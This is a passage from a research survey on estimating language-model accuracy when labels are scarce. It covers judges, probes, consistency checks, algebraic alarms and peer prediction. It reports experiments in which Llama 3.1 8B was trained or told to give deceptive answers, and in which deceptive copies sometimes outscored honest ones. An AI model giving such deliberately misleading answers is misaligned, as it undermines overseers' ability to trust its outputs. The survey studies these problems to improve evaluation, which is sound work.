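The models recognised the hardest problems, but difficulty ratings below about 6.5 did not predict how well they would do. Across all the ratings, the correlation with accuracy was only −0.185. A very high rating was a useful warning, but only 36% of the cases in which a model failed a problem all ten times were in the group with the highest ratings. Another 36% were in the two groups with the lowest ratings, where a tester would have the least reason to check.

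Akimitsu also added an irrelevant passage to each problem. Accuracy fell by about 12 percentage points, yet the models rated the altered problems slightly easier, by 0.18 points on average. That difference in ratings could be due to chance, but the ratings show no sign of the added difficulty.

A tester could instead ask a model how likely it is to succeed. A probability has a natural zero point, because 50% means the same thing for any set of questions. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) tested this by having models estimate their chances on 1,140 programming tasks before attempting them. Most of the models did better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve, but all of them were overconfident. Overconfidence puts the zero point in the wrong place, so if a model expects to get 70% of a set of yes/no questions right and gets 45%, the tester will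 mistake a hard task for an easy one.

It is also hard to tell which ratings to distrust. In *Predicting Disagreement with Human Raters in LLM-as-a-Judge Difficulty Assessment*, Ehara (2026) had two models rate the difficulty of 10,004 English sentences for language learners. He then used a smaller model to represent each sentence as a point in space, and looked for ratings that didn't fit the sentence's position. The best version of this method predicted disagreements with human raters with an AUC of 0.54 to 0.61, only slightly better than the 0.5 expected by chance.

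### Does a model reason longer about harder questions?

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the length of that reasoning might show how hard a question is for them. Measuring it requires running the model but doesn't require an answer key. Jung and Jung (2025), in *Reasoning Steps as Curriculum*, suggest counting the steps in a strong model's reasoning, because problems that take people more steps should also be harder for models. They offer this as a hypothesis and report no experiments.

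Others have found that length is only loosely related to difficulty for people. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) found correlations of 0.16 to 0.30 between the length of five models' reasoning on abstract puzzles and the time people spent on them. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, gave competition mathematics problems to GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The model wrote longer answers to problems that students found hard, even when it could solve them reliably. Its longer answers were also wrong more often, so length was also related to how hard the model found a problem. But a tester who sees a long answer can't tell whether the model is struggling or working through a problem that people find hard.

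Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, tested the idea on mazes, where they could measure difficulty exactly. They trained a small model to find paths by writing out the steps of a standard search algorithm, and measured each maze's complexity by the number of steps the algorithm needs. On mazes like those in its training data, the model wrote more when the maze was more complex, but on some other types of maze the length of its output was unrelated to complexity. On grids with no walls, where finding a path is trivial, it often wrote far too much and found a valid path only 5 times out of 100.

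Palod and colleagues conclude that the length of a model's attempt depends on how unfamiliar the problem is rather than how complex it is. Length may still be useful to a tester. The empty grids were easy for the algorithm but very hard for this model, so its long attempts may have been a fair sign of how hard they were for it. The study didn't test whether length predicted errors, and a small model trained only on mazes may behave differently from a large language model.

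Further training can also remove the signal. In *m2sv* (2026), models had to match a street-level photograph to a map. Gemini 3 Pro wrote more about the examples that took people longer. Smaller models became more accurate after extra training on the task, but wrote roughly the same amount whatever the difficulty. The comparison left out GPT-5 because it often gave an answer without showing any reasoning.

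### Looking inside the model

A tester with access to a model's activations can look for signs of difficulty before the model writes anything. Activations are the long lists of numbers that a language model computes from the text as it reads a question. A linear probe is a formula that multiplies each of these numbers by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers choose the weights so that the total predicts difficulty on questions whose difficulty they already know, then try the probe on new questions.

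Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, tested probes on 60 models. The best probes' predictions correlated at 0.88 with how hard students found competition mathematics problems, and at 0.81 with how hard people found programming contest problems. On school mathematics questions, where difficulty was measured by how often language models failed, the best probe reached only 0.58. The questions also differed, so the gap might have come from the material rather than from how difficulty was measured.

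Lugoloobi and colleagues then trained probes for both kinds of difficulty on the same competition problems. The table shows the correlations for two models, one of which they ran at three levels of reasoning effort.

| Model | Difficulty for students | Model's own success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | 0.83 | 0.50 |
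| GPT-OSS-20B, high effort | 0.83 | 0.40 |

The probes were much better at predicting what students find hard than what the model itself would get wrong, and the difference grew with reasoning effort. This may be because much of the outcome depends on the model's reasoning, which happens after the probe has made its prediction. Difficulty for students is also easier to detect from a question's wording. A formula that used only the words in the question reached a correlation of 0.72 to 0.74 with student difficulty. Probes don't depend on surface features alone, though. *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) found that a probe still tracked difficulty after controlling for a question's length and topic, and that it did better than the entropy of the model's first word.

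Lugoloobi and colleagues also trained probes to predict whether the most common of five answers would be right, which is close to what a tester who relies on self-consistency needs to know. Averaged over three sets of mathematics problems, the linear probe's AUC fell from 0.78 at low effort to 0.64 at high effort, while the accuracy of the most common answer rose from 86.6% to 92.0%. A more flexible probe scored 0.76 at high effort but was much worse than the linear one at predicting the model's success rate on the competition problems. The researchers still matched the accuracy of their best model on the MATH benchmark at about 70% lower cost by using probes to choose a model for each question.

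Unlike LLM compare, a probe of this kind measures difficulty on an absolute scale. It learns from right and wrong answers, so it can estimate the probability that a vote will be right. But Lugoloobi and colleagues needed 6,000 questions with known answers to train their probes on MATH, and they did not test whether a probe trained on mathematics would work on programming. For a new kind of task, the tester would have to label some of the questions before a probe could estimate the difficulty of the rest.

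## How many labels does it take to find out?

A handful of labels can be enough to show whether a task is easy or hard for a group of models. Agreement among the models can narrow a model's accuracy to two mirror-image values, so the labels only have to show which one is right. Measuring accuracy precisely takes many more labels. A judge's verdicts can reduce that number, but by no more than half if the judge is worse at its task than the model it grades.

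### Choosing between two values

Suppose a model answers yes/no questions, and its agreement with other models implies that its accuracy is either 80% or 20%. To find out which, a tester picks five questions at random, finds the correct answers, and checks whether the model got most of them right. A model with 80% accuracy gets at least three right 94% of the time, and a model with 20% accuracy gets at least three wrong equally often. Five labels are therefore enough to tell which accuracy is correct 94% of the time.

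The closer the two values are to 50%, the more labels the tester needs.

| Possible accuracies | Labels needed to choose correctly 95% of the time |
|---|---|
| 90% or 10% | 3 |
| 80% or 20% | 7 |
| 70% or 30% | 15 |
| 60% or 40% | about 65 |
| 55% or 45% | about 270 |

If p is the higher of the two values, the number of labels needed is roughly 2.7p(1 − p)/(p − 0.5)², except when that number is very small. Halving the distance between p and 0.5 about quadruples the number of labels.

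When there are several models, the tester needs the fewest labels by scoring the one whose accuracy is furthest from 50%. In the earlier example, the accuracies of models A, B and C were either 90%, 80% and 70% or 10%, 20% and 30%. If the tester scores A, three labels are enough to choose the correct set 97% of the time. Scoring only C would take 15 labels to reach 95%.

Researchers who train classifiers on both labelled and unlabelled data divide the work in the same way. *Sample Complexity of Nonparametric Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018) describes using unlabelled data to find the boundaries between groups of items, and labelled data to learn which class each group belongs to. *Improvability Through Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019), a survey, explains that if the unlabelled data fully determine two groups, labels are needed only to choose between two alternatives. The chance of a mistake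 then falls exponentially with the number of labels. In the 80% or 20% example, that chance is 5.8% with five labels, 0.4% with 15 and 0.04% with 25.

Five labels are much less informative if agreement hasn't already narrowed the possibilities to two. A model that gets four out of five right could plausibly have an accuracy as low as 34%.

### When the sample misleads

This test assumes that the labels are correct. Random mistakes mostly increase the number of labels needed. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a model with 55% accuracy appears to have 54%, and the tester needs about 420 labels instead of 270. Mistakes that the labeller shares with the models are worse. Someone who believes that 119 is prime will confirm the models' wrong answer, and more labels from the same person won't help.

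The tester also has to choose the items at random. An expert who labels only the questions that are quick to answer will probably produce a sample easier than the full task. A hospital that orders biopsies only for suspicious scans will have few labels for the scans that looked healthy. *Semi-Supervised Classification with Informative Missing Labels in Weibull Mixture Models* (2026) makes a related point about its own statistical model, which can use labels to tell the two classes apart only if both classes can appear among the labelled items.

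Even a random sample of correct labels can fail to reveal a hard part of a task. Suppose a panel's vote is right on 95% of the easy items, which make up 80% of the task, and on 20% of the hard items, which make up the rest. The vote is then right on 80% of all items, so it passes the five-label test 94% of the time, even though it is wrong on most of the hard items. About a third of five-item samples contain no hard items.

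A tester who suspects that one kind of item is harder should therefore test it separately. Seven labels from the hard fifth would usually be enough to show that the vote is wrong there, but a random sample of the whole task would need about 35 labels to include seven of those items.

### Correcting a judge's average

A judge can be right most of the time and still rank models in the wrong order. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves that this happens on yes/no questions when every model is right wherever the judge is right, and on some other questions too. Suppose the judge answers 80 of 100 yes/no questions correctly, model X answers those and five more correctly, and model Y answers those and 15 more correctly. If the judge's answers are used as the key, X scores 95% because it also shares 15 of the judge's 20 mistakes. Y is the better model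 but scores only 85%, because it shares just five of them.

A few labels can correct such errors. The basic method, which *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced under that name, estimates a model's accuracy as

judge's average score on the unlabelled answers + average of (true score − judge's score) on the labelled answers.

Suppose a judge accepts 60% of 10,000 unlabelled answers. On another 100 answers, which experts have labelled, the judge accepts 62 and the experts accept 50. The judge's rate is 12 percentage points too high there, so we subtract 12 from 60 and estimate that experts would accept 48% of the 10,000. If the labelled answers are a random sample, this correction removes the judge's bias on average, however bad the judge is.

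The correction is uncertain because it comes from only 100 answers. If the judge's errors vary more than the true scores do, the estimate is less precise than one based on the labels alone. *Prediction-Powered Inference* describes a deforestation analysis in which a poor predictor raised the number of labels needed to detect an effect from 35 to 40.

Later versions reduce this risk by multiplying the judge's scores by a weight, which can be zero if the judge is useless. With the best weight, using the judge never makes the estimate less precise. But the tester has to estimate that weight, and *No Free Lunch* (2025) points out that the method still relies heavily on the small labelled sample, even with unlimited verdicts from the judge.

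Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) show in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* that when a judge helps compare two systems, the share of human labels it saves is approximately ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the judge's score differences and the human ones. A correlation of 0.7 saves about half the labels. A correlation of −0.7 saves just as many, so a reliably wrong judge is as useful as a reliably right one once we can tell from the labels which it is.

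Gao and colleagues tested the method on machine translation, using data with human scores for every output so they could check the results. With only GEMBA, a metric based on a language model, their 95% confidence intervals contained the true difference between two systems about 30% of the time. Adding human labels brought that share close to 95%, and the intervals were still narrower than those from the labels alone. With few labels, the usual significance test could report too many differences that did not exist. A permutation test, which repeatedly flips the signs of the observed differences at random, was more reliable.

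Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, turns the same idea into a planning rule. If a study would need n human labels without a judge, it needs at least n(1 − ρ²) with one. For a study that would need 200 labels and a judge with ρ² = 0.7, the minimum is 60. With 2,000 verdicts from the judge, the study needs 65 human labels, so further verdicts would save at most five more. The tester first needs a pilot study to estimate ρ².

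### Why a weaker judge can at most double the data

Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on how many labels any unbiased method of this kind can save. If the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model's answers, ρ² can't exceed 0.5. However many verdicts the judge gives, they then help at most as much as doubling the labelled data.

Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right. A judge that is no more accurate than the model makes at least ten mistakes grading those answers. At best, it rejects all ten wrong answers and also ten right ones, so half of its rejections are false alarms. This gives ρ² = 0.44, so 100 labels used with this judge are as informative as about 180 labels alone. A judge that accepts every answer is also right 90% of the time, but its verdicts are useless because they are the same for right and wrong answers. As the model's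 accuracy approaches 100%, the best possible ρ² for a judge no more accurate than the model approaches 0.5.

The factor-of-two limit applies even to a judge that is 99% accurate if the model is at least as accurate, because the model errors the tester wants to count are then no more common than the judge's own. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises to a factor of four.

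Dorner and colleagues calculated the largest possible gains on MMLU and MT-Bench using models from 2023 and 2024. The gains stayed below a factor of two, and were often much smaller, except when leading models judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B on MMLU. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes/no verdicts helped a little, but the gains still didn't exceed the limit when the evaluated model was stronger than the judge. Newer models don't affect the proof, but they do change which judges are better than the models they evaluate.

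The limit doesn't apply if judging an answer is much easier than producing it, as with factoring large numbers.

### Getting more from the unlabelled answers

The debiasing formula uses only the judge's average error. A tester can also use the labels to estimate how often the judge flags bad answers and how often it flags good ones. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses these two rates to test whether a model's failure rate is below a chosen limit. Suppose a judge flags 80% of bad answers and 10% of good ones. If the model fails 5% of the time, the judge should flag about 13.5% of its answers. If the judge flags clearly fewer, the tester can conclude that the model's failure rate is below 5%.

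This also works if the judge flags good answers more often than bad ones, but not if it flags both equally often. The test has to allow for uncertainty in the judge's two rates, which weakens it. In simulations with 100 human labels and 10,000 verdicts, Feng and colleagues found that every practical method did much worse than a version of their own method that was given the exact rates.

With few labels, estimates of the judge's error rates can be far off. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) therefore restrict these rates to a range based on the labelled data. Within that range, they find the judge error rates and the failure rate that make all the labels and verdicts most likely. If experts found 20 failures and the judge caught 16 of them, they would only allow catch rates between roughly 67% and 87%.

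The bounds make the estimate more stable but can bias it if the judge's true rates fall outside them. On datasets of toxic comments and unsafe responses, the average squared error was up to about 9% lower than with methods such as weighted debiasing, roughly the same improvement as having 10% more labels. Estimating the judge's rates separately for answers it judged with more and with less confidence reduced the error by up to about 30%.

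Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data*, get larger gains by evaluating several classifiers together. Their method, SSME, groups items for which the classifiers assign similar combinations of class probabilities. It treats each group as a class and uses the labelled items to help match groups to classes. It then estimates the probability that each unlabelled item belongs to each class, and scores the classifiers against these estimates.

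With 20 labels and 1,000 unlabelled items, SSME estimated accuracy to within 1.5 percentage points on average across five yes/no tasks. Averaged over accuracy and three other measures, its error was 5.1 times smaller than that of estimates made from the labels alone. The advantage shrank with more labels, falling for accuracy from 5.6 times with 20 labels to 1.6 times with 100. On two tasks that used language models as classifiers, the average improvement was 2.3 times.

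These gains don't contradict the limit Dorner and colleagues proved, which covers unbiased methods that make no assumptions about how a judge's verdicts relate to the questions. SSME assumes the groups it finds correspond to the true classes. If the classifiers share a misconception, the groups may reflect the misconception instead. SSME also starts from the classifiers' average predictions, which favor the wrong answers on a hard task, and 20 labels may not be enough to correct this.

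Adding more LLM judges is no substitute for labels. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) tested a panel of 32 models on three language tasks from ChaosNLI, a dataset with many human labels for each item. Because the models made so many of the same errors, the panel was equivalent to only about two independent votes. It predicted how human opinions would split about as well as two to four randomly chosen people would. By extrapolation, even an unlimited number of similar judges would predict that split hardly any better.

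### Which items should experts label?

A judge can be uncertain about an item because it has too little evidence about how experts would label it, or because the experts themselves disagree. Sending experts the items on which the judge is least certain therefore won't always put labels where they reveal the most. Suppose the judge predicts an even split on two items. Ten experts have already split five to five on the first, and nobody has labelled the second. The judge looks equally uncertain about both, but an eleventh label for the first would reveal little, while one label for the second could reveal a lot.

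*Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) separates the two kinds of uncertainty by counting the judge's prediction as a certain number of labels and adding the real ones. The method learns that number from existing labels. On ChaosNLI, each prediction counted as about five labels.

Lail then chose a tenth of the items for further labelling. Choosing the items where the judge's ignorance was greatest removed 83% more error than choosing those with the most total uncertainty. But choosing the items with the fewest existing labels worked about as well, because the judge was similarly reliable on all the items. That rule doesn't help a tester who has no labels yet, and it is unclear whether Lail's method would do better than this rule on real data where the judge knows some items much better than others.

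The same study shows why a tester shouldn't rely on the confidence a judge reports. GPT-5.6 Terra predicted the results of rolling three-sided dice from written descriptions. When a description contained no useful information, the model reported an average confidence of 91 out of 100. When the description revealed only that the die was weighted, confidence fell to 0.4, but the predictions were about as inaccurate as before.

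Labelling only uncertain items also misses the errors that models repeat confidently. In the financial question study, most of the errors were in the high-consistency group. The small sample that Zhang and colleagues recommend labelling should therefore include items from that group. They also advise testers to publish the group's error rate, its share of all errors, and how often the model repeats the same wrong answer. If six of 100 labelled answers from the group are wrong, its true error rate is probably between 2% and 13%. To rule out an error rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence, the tester would need to label 59 answers and find no errors.

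Choosing items deliberately makes the labelled sample unrepresentative, so a simple average would be misleading. Kim sets each item's chance of selection in advance and gives more weight to items that were less likely to be chosen. The tester can then label more of the items where the judge predicts human ratings poorly. In one example, half of the items have ρ² = 0.8 and the other half 0.3. The best design needs 33 labels from the first half and 61 from the second, or 94 in total, compared with about 101 when both halves are sampled equally. The largest saving Kim found was 12.9%, so a tester who isn't sure where the judge is weak loses little by sampling at random.

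### When no expert can supply labels

Without trusted labels, a tester can still correct for a judge's bias, but must assume how large the correction should be. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) makes this point about judges that may prefer longer answers. If longer answers win more often, the judge may be biased towards length, or the longer answers may really be better. The verdicts alone don't show how much each explanation contributes.

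The paper suggests checking the assumption with a few trusted labels for each judge and task. Of the 15 judges it tested, the cheap ones strongly favoured longer answers but the frontier models did not, so a correction that suits one judge could make another less accurate. Testers who control how answers are presented can isolate the effect of presentation without labels by showing a judge the same content in different forms. But this measures only one bias, and a judge unaffected by length can still make factual errors, such as accepting that 119 is prime.

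One could also borrow a judge's error rates from a similar task that has labels, as Shen and colleagues suggest for future work. This relies on the judge making the same kinds of mistakes on both tasks, which is least certain when the unlabelled task is harder. If no outside evidence favours one of the two possible accuracies, the tester should report both, for example "either 80% or 20%".

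## Which methods could work when most evaluators are wrong?

When most evaluators are wrong, a tester can sometimes still expose the mistake or even recover the right answer. To do so, the tester has to replace the assumption that most evaluators are right with another one, such as that mistakes lead to contradictions, that evaluators can predict each other's votes, or that a rubric correctly defines the right answer. Each of these assumptions holds on some hard tasks, but without labels the tester often can't tell which tasks those are.

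### Looking for contradictions

A model that calls 119 prime may also say that 7 times 17 is 119. This contradiction proves that the model has made a mistake, no matter how many other models agree that 119 is prime.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) turn this idea into a general method in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. The tester writes a rule that the right answers must obey, even if nobody knows those answers, and looks for cases where a model's answers break it. For example, a football team can't win the World Cup without getting through the group stage. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning and a 40% chance of getting through the group stage, at least one forecast is wrong, though the tester can't tell which.

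They first tried this on Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than people do. Rotating or mirroring a board doesn't change who is winning if there are no pawns and neither side can castle. But on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, Leela's evaluations of such boards differed by more than 0.25 for 0.6% of 200,000 positions. A tester can therefore find errors in the program's evaluations even though no person is good enough to grade them. Letting the program search eight times as much reduced these failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6.

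Language models from 2023 broke the rules far more often. GPT-4's probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to less than 80% or more than 120% in 10.9% of cases. Fluri and colleagues reduced this to 2.9% by telling the model to consider each question together with its opposite, but large differences between its answers to paraphrased questions became more common, rising from 12.5% to 17.3%. This is limited evidence that a model can improve on one check without becoming more consistent overall.

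Consistency may also help rank forecasters. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) found that, across a range of forecasters, scores on some consistency checks correlated strongly with forecast accuracy. If this correlation also holds for events decades away, a tester could use those checks to compare forecasts of such events.

A model can pass the checks with answers that are wrong but consistent. For example, it could answer that 119 is prime, that 7 doesn't divide it, and that 7 times 17 is 117. But to stay consistent under further questions, it would have to get more and more arithmetic wrong. The method should therefore work best when a question is connected to many others that the tester can ask. A wrong date for a minor battle has few such connections, so it could easily go unnoticed.

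### What the counts can rule out

Disagreement between evaluators can also prove that something is wrong. In *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers*, Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj (2024) had three language models grade another model's solutions to 281 arithmetic problems. They required each grader to recognise more than half of the wrong solutions and more than half of the correct ones.

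Mistral Large marked only 27 solutions wrong. If these included more than half of the wrong solutions, there were fewer than 54 wrong solutions in total. GPT-4 Turbo marked only 47 solutions correct. If these included more than half of the correct solutions, there were fewer than 94 correct ones, and so more than 187 wrong ones. These totals contradict each other, so either Mistral Large recognised at most half of the wrong solutions or GPT-4 Turbo recognised at most half of the correct ones. The labels showed that both were true, as Mistral Large recognised 11% of the wrong solutions and GPT-4 Turbo recognised 48% of the correct ones.

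This alarm never goes off without cause, but it can't identify the faulty grader. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* points out that comparing verdicts item by item makes it more sensitive. Suppose two graders each accept 50 of 100 answers, but never the same ones. Their totals match, but exactly one of them is right about each answer, so they can't both be right more than half the time. If the graders make the same mistakes, however, they don't disagree, and the alarm doesn't go off.

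Corrada-Emmanuel (2024), in *Algebraic Evaluation Theorems*, goes further and estimates the graders' accuracies, assuming that their errors are independent. With three graders, the method uses the frequencies of all eight possible combinations of verdicts to estimate each grader's accuracy separately for each kind of item. This again leaves two mirror-image solutions, and Corrada-Emmanuel chooses the one with the higher average accuracy, weighting all graders and both kinds of item equally.

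This assumption can hold even when the majority is usually wrong. *Evaluating LLMs that grade other LLMs*, a demonstration of Corrada-Emmanuel's NTQR software, gives an example with the same 281 solutions and a slightly different panel. The table compares the estimates with the graders' true accuracies.

| Grader | Wrong solutions recognised | Estimate | Correct solutions recognised | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
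| Gemini Pro | 8.9% | 8.0% | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Mistral | 11.0% | 13.4% | 97.7% | 103.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.0% | 92.8% | 47.7% | 49.6% |

The majority verdict was right on only 30% of the solutions, because 84% of the solutions were wrong and two of the three graders accepted nearly everything. A tester who trusted the majority would have concluded that 16% were wrong, while the algebraic estimate was 78%.

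The demonstration used the true labels to choose between the two solutions, but the rule based on average accuracy would have made the same choice, because the estimates in the table average 59% and their mirror images average 41%. If the graders' true average had been below 50%, the rule would have chosen the wrong solution.

Mistral's estimated accuracy of 103.6% is impossible, which shows that the graders' errors weren't exactly independent. An irrational estimate would also show this, because accuracy on a finite test is always a ratio of whole numbers. But real graders' errors are almost never exactly independent, and the impossible estimate appeared here even though they were nearly so. A tester therefore can't use these signs to distinguish a harmless overlap in errors from a serious one. This is the method's main weakness, because language models often share errors.

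The same calculation can find items on which the majority is probably wrong. In *Algebraic Evaluation Theorems*, three small neural networks used census records to predict whether 20,000 people had jobs. One of the two answers was right for only 10% of the records. When exactly two networks chose that answer, they were wrong 71% of the time, and the algebraic method, without using labels, had estimated 73%. Using the third network's answer in those cases reduced the error rate from 15.0% to 8.6%, which is only slightly better than the 10% that would come from always giving the more common answer. Corrada-Emmanuel also trained the networks on separate data and features to make their errors nearly independent, which a tester can't do with commercial language models.

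### The surprisingly popular answer

Prelec, Seung and McCoy proposed a method for overruling a wrong majority in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (2017). Each person answers a question and predicts how many others will choose each answer. The method selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted, even if only a minority chose it.

The best-known example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes and expect most others to agree. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but they also expect many others to say yes. "No" therefore gets more votes than people predicted, and the rule selects it.

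The same reasoning can work for the vote on 119. Suppose the models know that 95% of models would call a number like this prime if it were prime, and 80% would if it were not. A model that is unsure which case applies should predict that between 80% and 95% will vote "prime". The actual share will be below these predictions if 119 isn't prime (80%) and above them if it is (95%).

Suppose the four models that vote "prime" predict that 92% of models will vote that way, and the one that votes "not prime" predicts 83%. The average prediction for "prime" is about 90%, but only 80% vote for it. "Not prime" gets 20% of the vote, about twice its predicted share, so the rule selects the right answer even though most of the models voted against it.

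The rule can work when the majority is wrong, but only if an answer gets more votes when it is true than when it is false, and the evaluators have a good idea of how the vote would go in each case. If the models had predicted that only 70% would vote "prime", the actual 80% would have exceeded the prediction, and the rule would have chosen "prime", the wrong answer. The rule also can't select an answer that nobody gives.

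Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on people, and it made fewer mistakes than majority voting. Language models may be worse at the predictions it needs, because the research on difficulty showed that they can be better at recognising what is hard for people than what is hard for models. If a model predicts how people would vote instead of how the other models will vote, the tester will compare the votes with the wrong baseline. A tester could check for this by having the models predict each other's answers on questions with known answers, including some that most of the models get wrong.

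### Scoring answers by how well they predict others

Peer prediction is a related method, which economists developed to reward honest reports when nobody can check them. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply it to language models. A separate model, here called the predictor, estimates how likely one model's answer is before and after seeing another model's answer. The model whose answer the predictor sees earns

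log P(other answer, given this answer) − log P(other answer).

For example, if seeing model A's answer raises the predictor's probability for model B's answer from 10% to 40%, A's score is log 4, or about 1.4. If it lowers the probability, A's score is negative. The tester adds up these scores over all pairs of models.

The idea is that informed answers are better at predicting other answers. Someone who has solved a tricky problem can often guess which mistakes others will make, but someone who has fallen for the trick can't predict the right solution. Qiu and colleagues also rely on a theorem that if all the models share the same beliefs about how their answers are related, none can expect a higher score by being the only one to lie.

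But "honest" in this theorem means that a model reports what it believes. Five models that all believe 119 is prime would be honest, and their answers might predict each other very well. The theorem shows that models have a reason not to lie, but it doesn't show that the highest-scoring answers are right.

Qiu and colleagues tested the method on 37,079 questions from 85 subjects. They first trained Llama 3.1 8B to give deceptive answers, which made it less accurate, and then retrained it using peer prediction scores. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the predictor had only 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth as many as the retrained model. Retraining with verdicts from an ordinary judge with 7 billion parameters worked less well.

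Small predictors often did better than larger ones, perhaps because they can't solve the questions themselves and have to rely on the answer they see. Their predictions therefore improve a lot when that answer is honest and get much worse when it is deceptive. The table shows how strongly the scores correlated with whether answers were correct.

| Parameters of the model doing the scoring | Peer prediction | Ordinary judge |
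|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 500 million | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

These correlations are low partly because each answer is either right or wrong. Even so, peer prediction beat judging when the scoring model was small, but did worse when it was large. With the 7-billion-parameter predictor, wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones. Qiu and colleagues advise testers to try several predictors on a small labelled set and pick the best, so in practice the method still needs some labels.

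The correlation between average scores and average accuracy also varied by subject. It was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

Another experiment used four copies of Llama 3.1 8B and varied how many were told to deceive, including cases where most were. With Mistral 7B as the predictor, the honest copies scored higher when one copy was deceptive, but the deceptive copies scored higher when there were two or three. With a predictor of 360 million parameters, the honest copies still scored higher when two were deceptive, and the results were mixed when three were.

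Peer prediction can therefore sometimes resist a dishonest majority, but this is limited evidence that it can resist a mistaken one. The deceptive copies had the same knowledge as the honest ones but had instructions to mislead. Models that share a misconception don't know the right answer, and their explanations may be just as coherent as correct ones.

### Testing an evaluator against a rubric

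Cryptographers can check that someone knows a secret without learning it. *Algorithmically Establishing Trust in Evaluators* (de Wynter, 2025) adapts this idea to evaluators in its No-Data Algorithm. The algorithm assumes that a rubric, a list of yes/no criteria, determines the right label once somebody decides how to combine the results.

After labelling an item, the evaluator has to produce a similar item that should get the same label. A verifier then chooses one of two challenges at random:

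- **Structure:** For each relevant part of the original item, does the new item contain a part that gives the same results on the individual criteria?
- **Overall result:** Does the new item as a whole give the same list of results as the original?

An evaluator that doesn't know how to label the item might prepare for one challenge, but the proof shows that it can't prepare for both. Its chance of getting through r rounds undetected is (1/4)^r, or about 1.6% after three rounds.

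For example, a number between 10 and 120 is prime if it isn't divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7, so these four tests can serve as a rubric. An evaluator that judges that 119 passes all four might offer 113 as a similar number. A verifier that can divide would find that 7 divides 119 but not 113, so the evaluator would fail.

If the tester forgot to include 7 in the rubric, 119 and 113 would give the same results, and the evaluator could call 119 prime and still pass every round, no matter how many were run. de Wynter acknowledges that the guarantee applies to the label the rubric defines, which may not be the label the tester wants. The verifier must also apply the criteria correctly. In this example, a verifier that can do so could easily work out the answer without the evaluator.

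The table shows the main results of two experiments. In one, evaluators classified strings of zeros and ones. In the other, GPT-4.1 assessed a chatbot's responses in West Frisian, a language with few labelled datasets. The labels were available, so the evaluators' true accuracy is known.

| Evaluator | Knows how to label the items? | Items passed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, strings | Yes | 100% | 62% |
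| Decision tree, strings | No | 5% | 54% |
| o3-mini, strings | Yes | 81% | 99.8% |
| o3-mini, strings | No | 28% | 61% |
| GPT-4.1, West Frisian | Yes | 86–88% | 76% |
| GPT-4.1, West Frisian | No | 1% | 52% |

The challenges clearly separated evaluators that had learned the labelling rule from those that hadn't. But the share of items passed did not predict accuracy well. The decision tree, a simple classifier, passed the challenges on every item in its familiar task but labelled 38% of the items wrongly, while o3-mini passed less often and made almost no mistakes.

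The West Frisian test comes closest to real use, but GPT-4.1 served as both evaluator and verifier, with different prompts that de Wynter had tuned on cases with known labels. If it misunderstood a criterion in the same way in both roles, the challenges might not reveal the mistake. The rubric was also ambiguous, since it required the chatbot to answer "even if its answer is wrong" but also required the answer to be correct. The method still worked, but a tester without labels would have had trouble telling whether the ambiguity mattered.

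### Finding labels that fit together

Unsupervised elicitation tries to draw out what a model already knows without telling it any right answers. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, do this by searching for a set of labels that make sense together. Their method gives each possible set of labels the score

α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions,

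where α sets the balance between the two parts. Mutual predictability measures how confidently the model can infer each label from all the other labelled items. It is high when the labels follow one clear concept, such as whether a solution is mathematically correct. But labelling every item "true" would also make the labels easy to predict, so the method subtracts points for contradictions, such as two different answers to the same problem both being "true".

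There are too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so the search typically starts with eight random labels and adds or changes one at a time. It usually keeps changes that improve the score, but early on it sometimes accepts a worse score to avoid getting stuck. In a test where all the starting labels were wrong, final accuracy fell only moderately, because the search could correct them later.

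The results were close to those from training on correct labels. When judging solutions to school mathematics problems, a Llama model reached 77.0% accuracy with the unsupervised labels and 78.1% with the correct ones. On a benchmark of common misconceptions, the figures were 90.9% and 92.0%. Asking the same pretrained models directly was often no better than guessing, so the method can work even when the model's first answers aren't mostly right.

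The method can also do better than human evaluators. When Wen and colleagues asked which of two blog posts a man had written, people were right 60% of the time. The method was right about 80% of the time, roughly the same as with correct labels.

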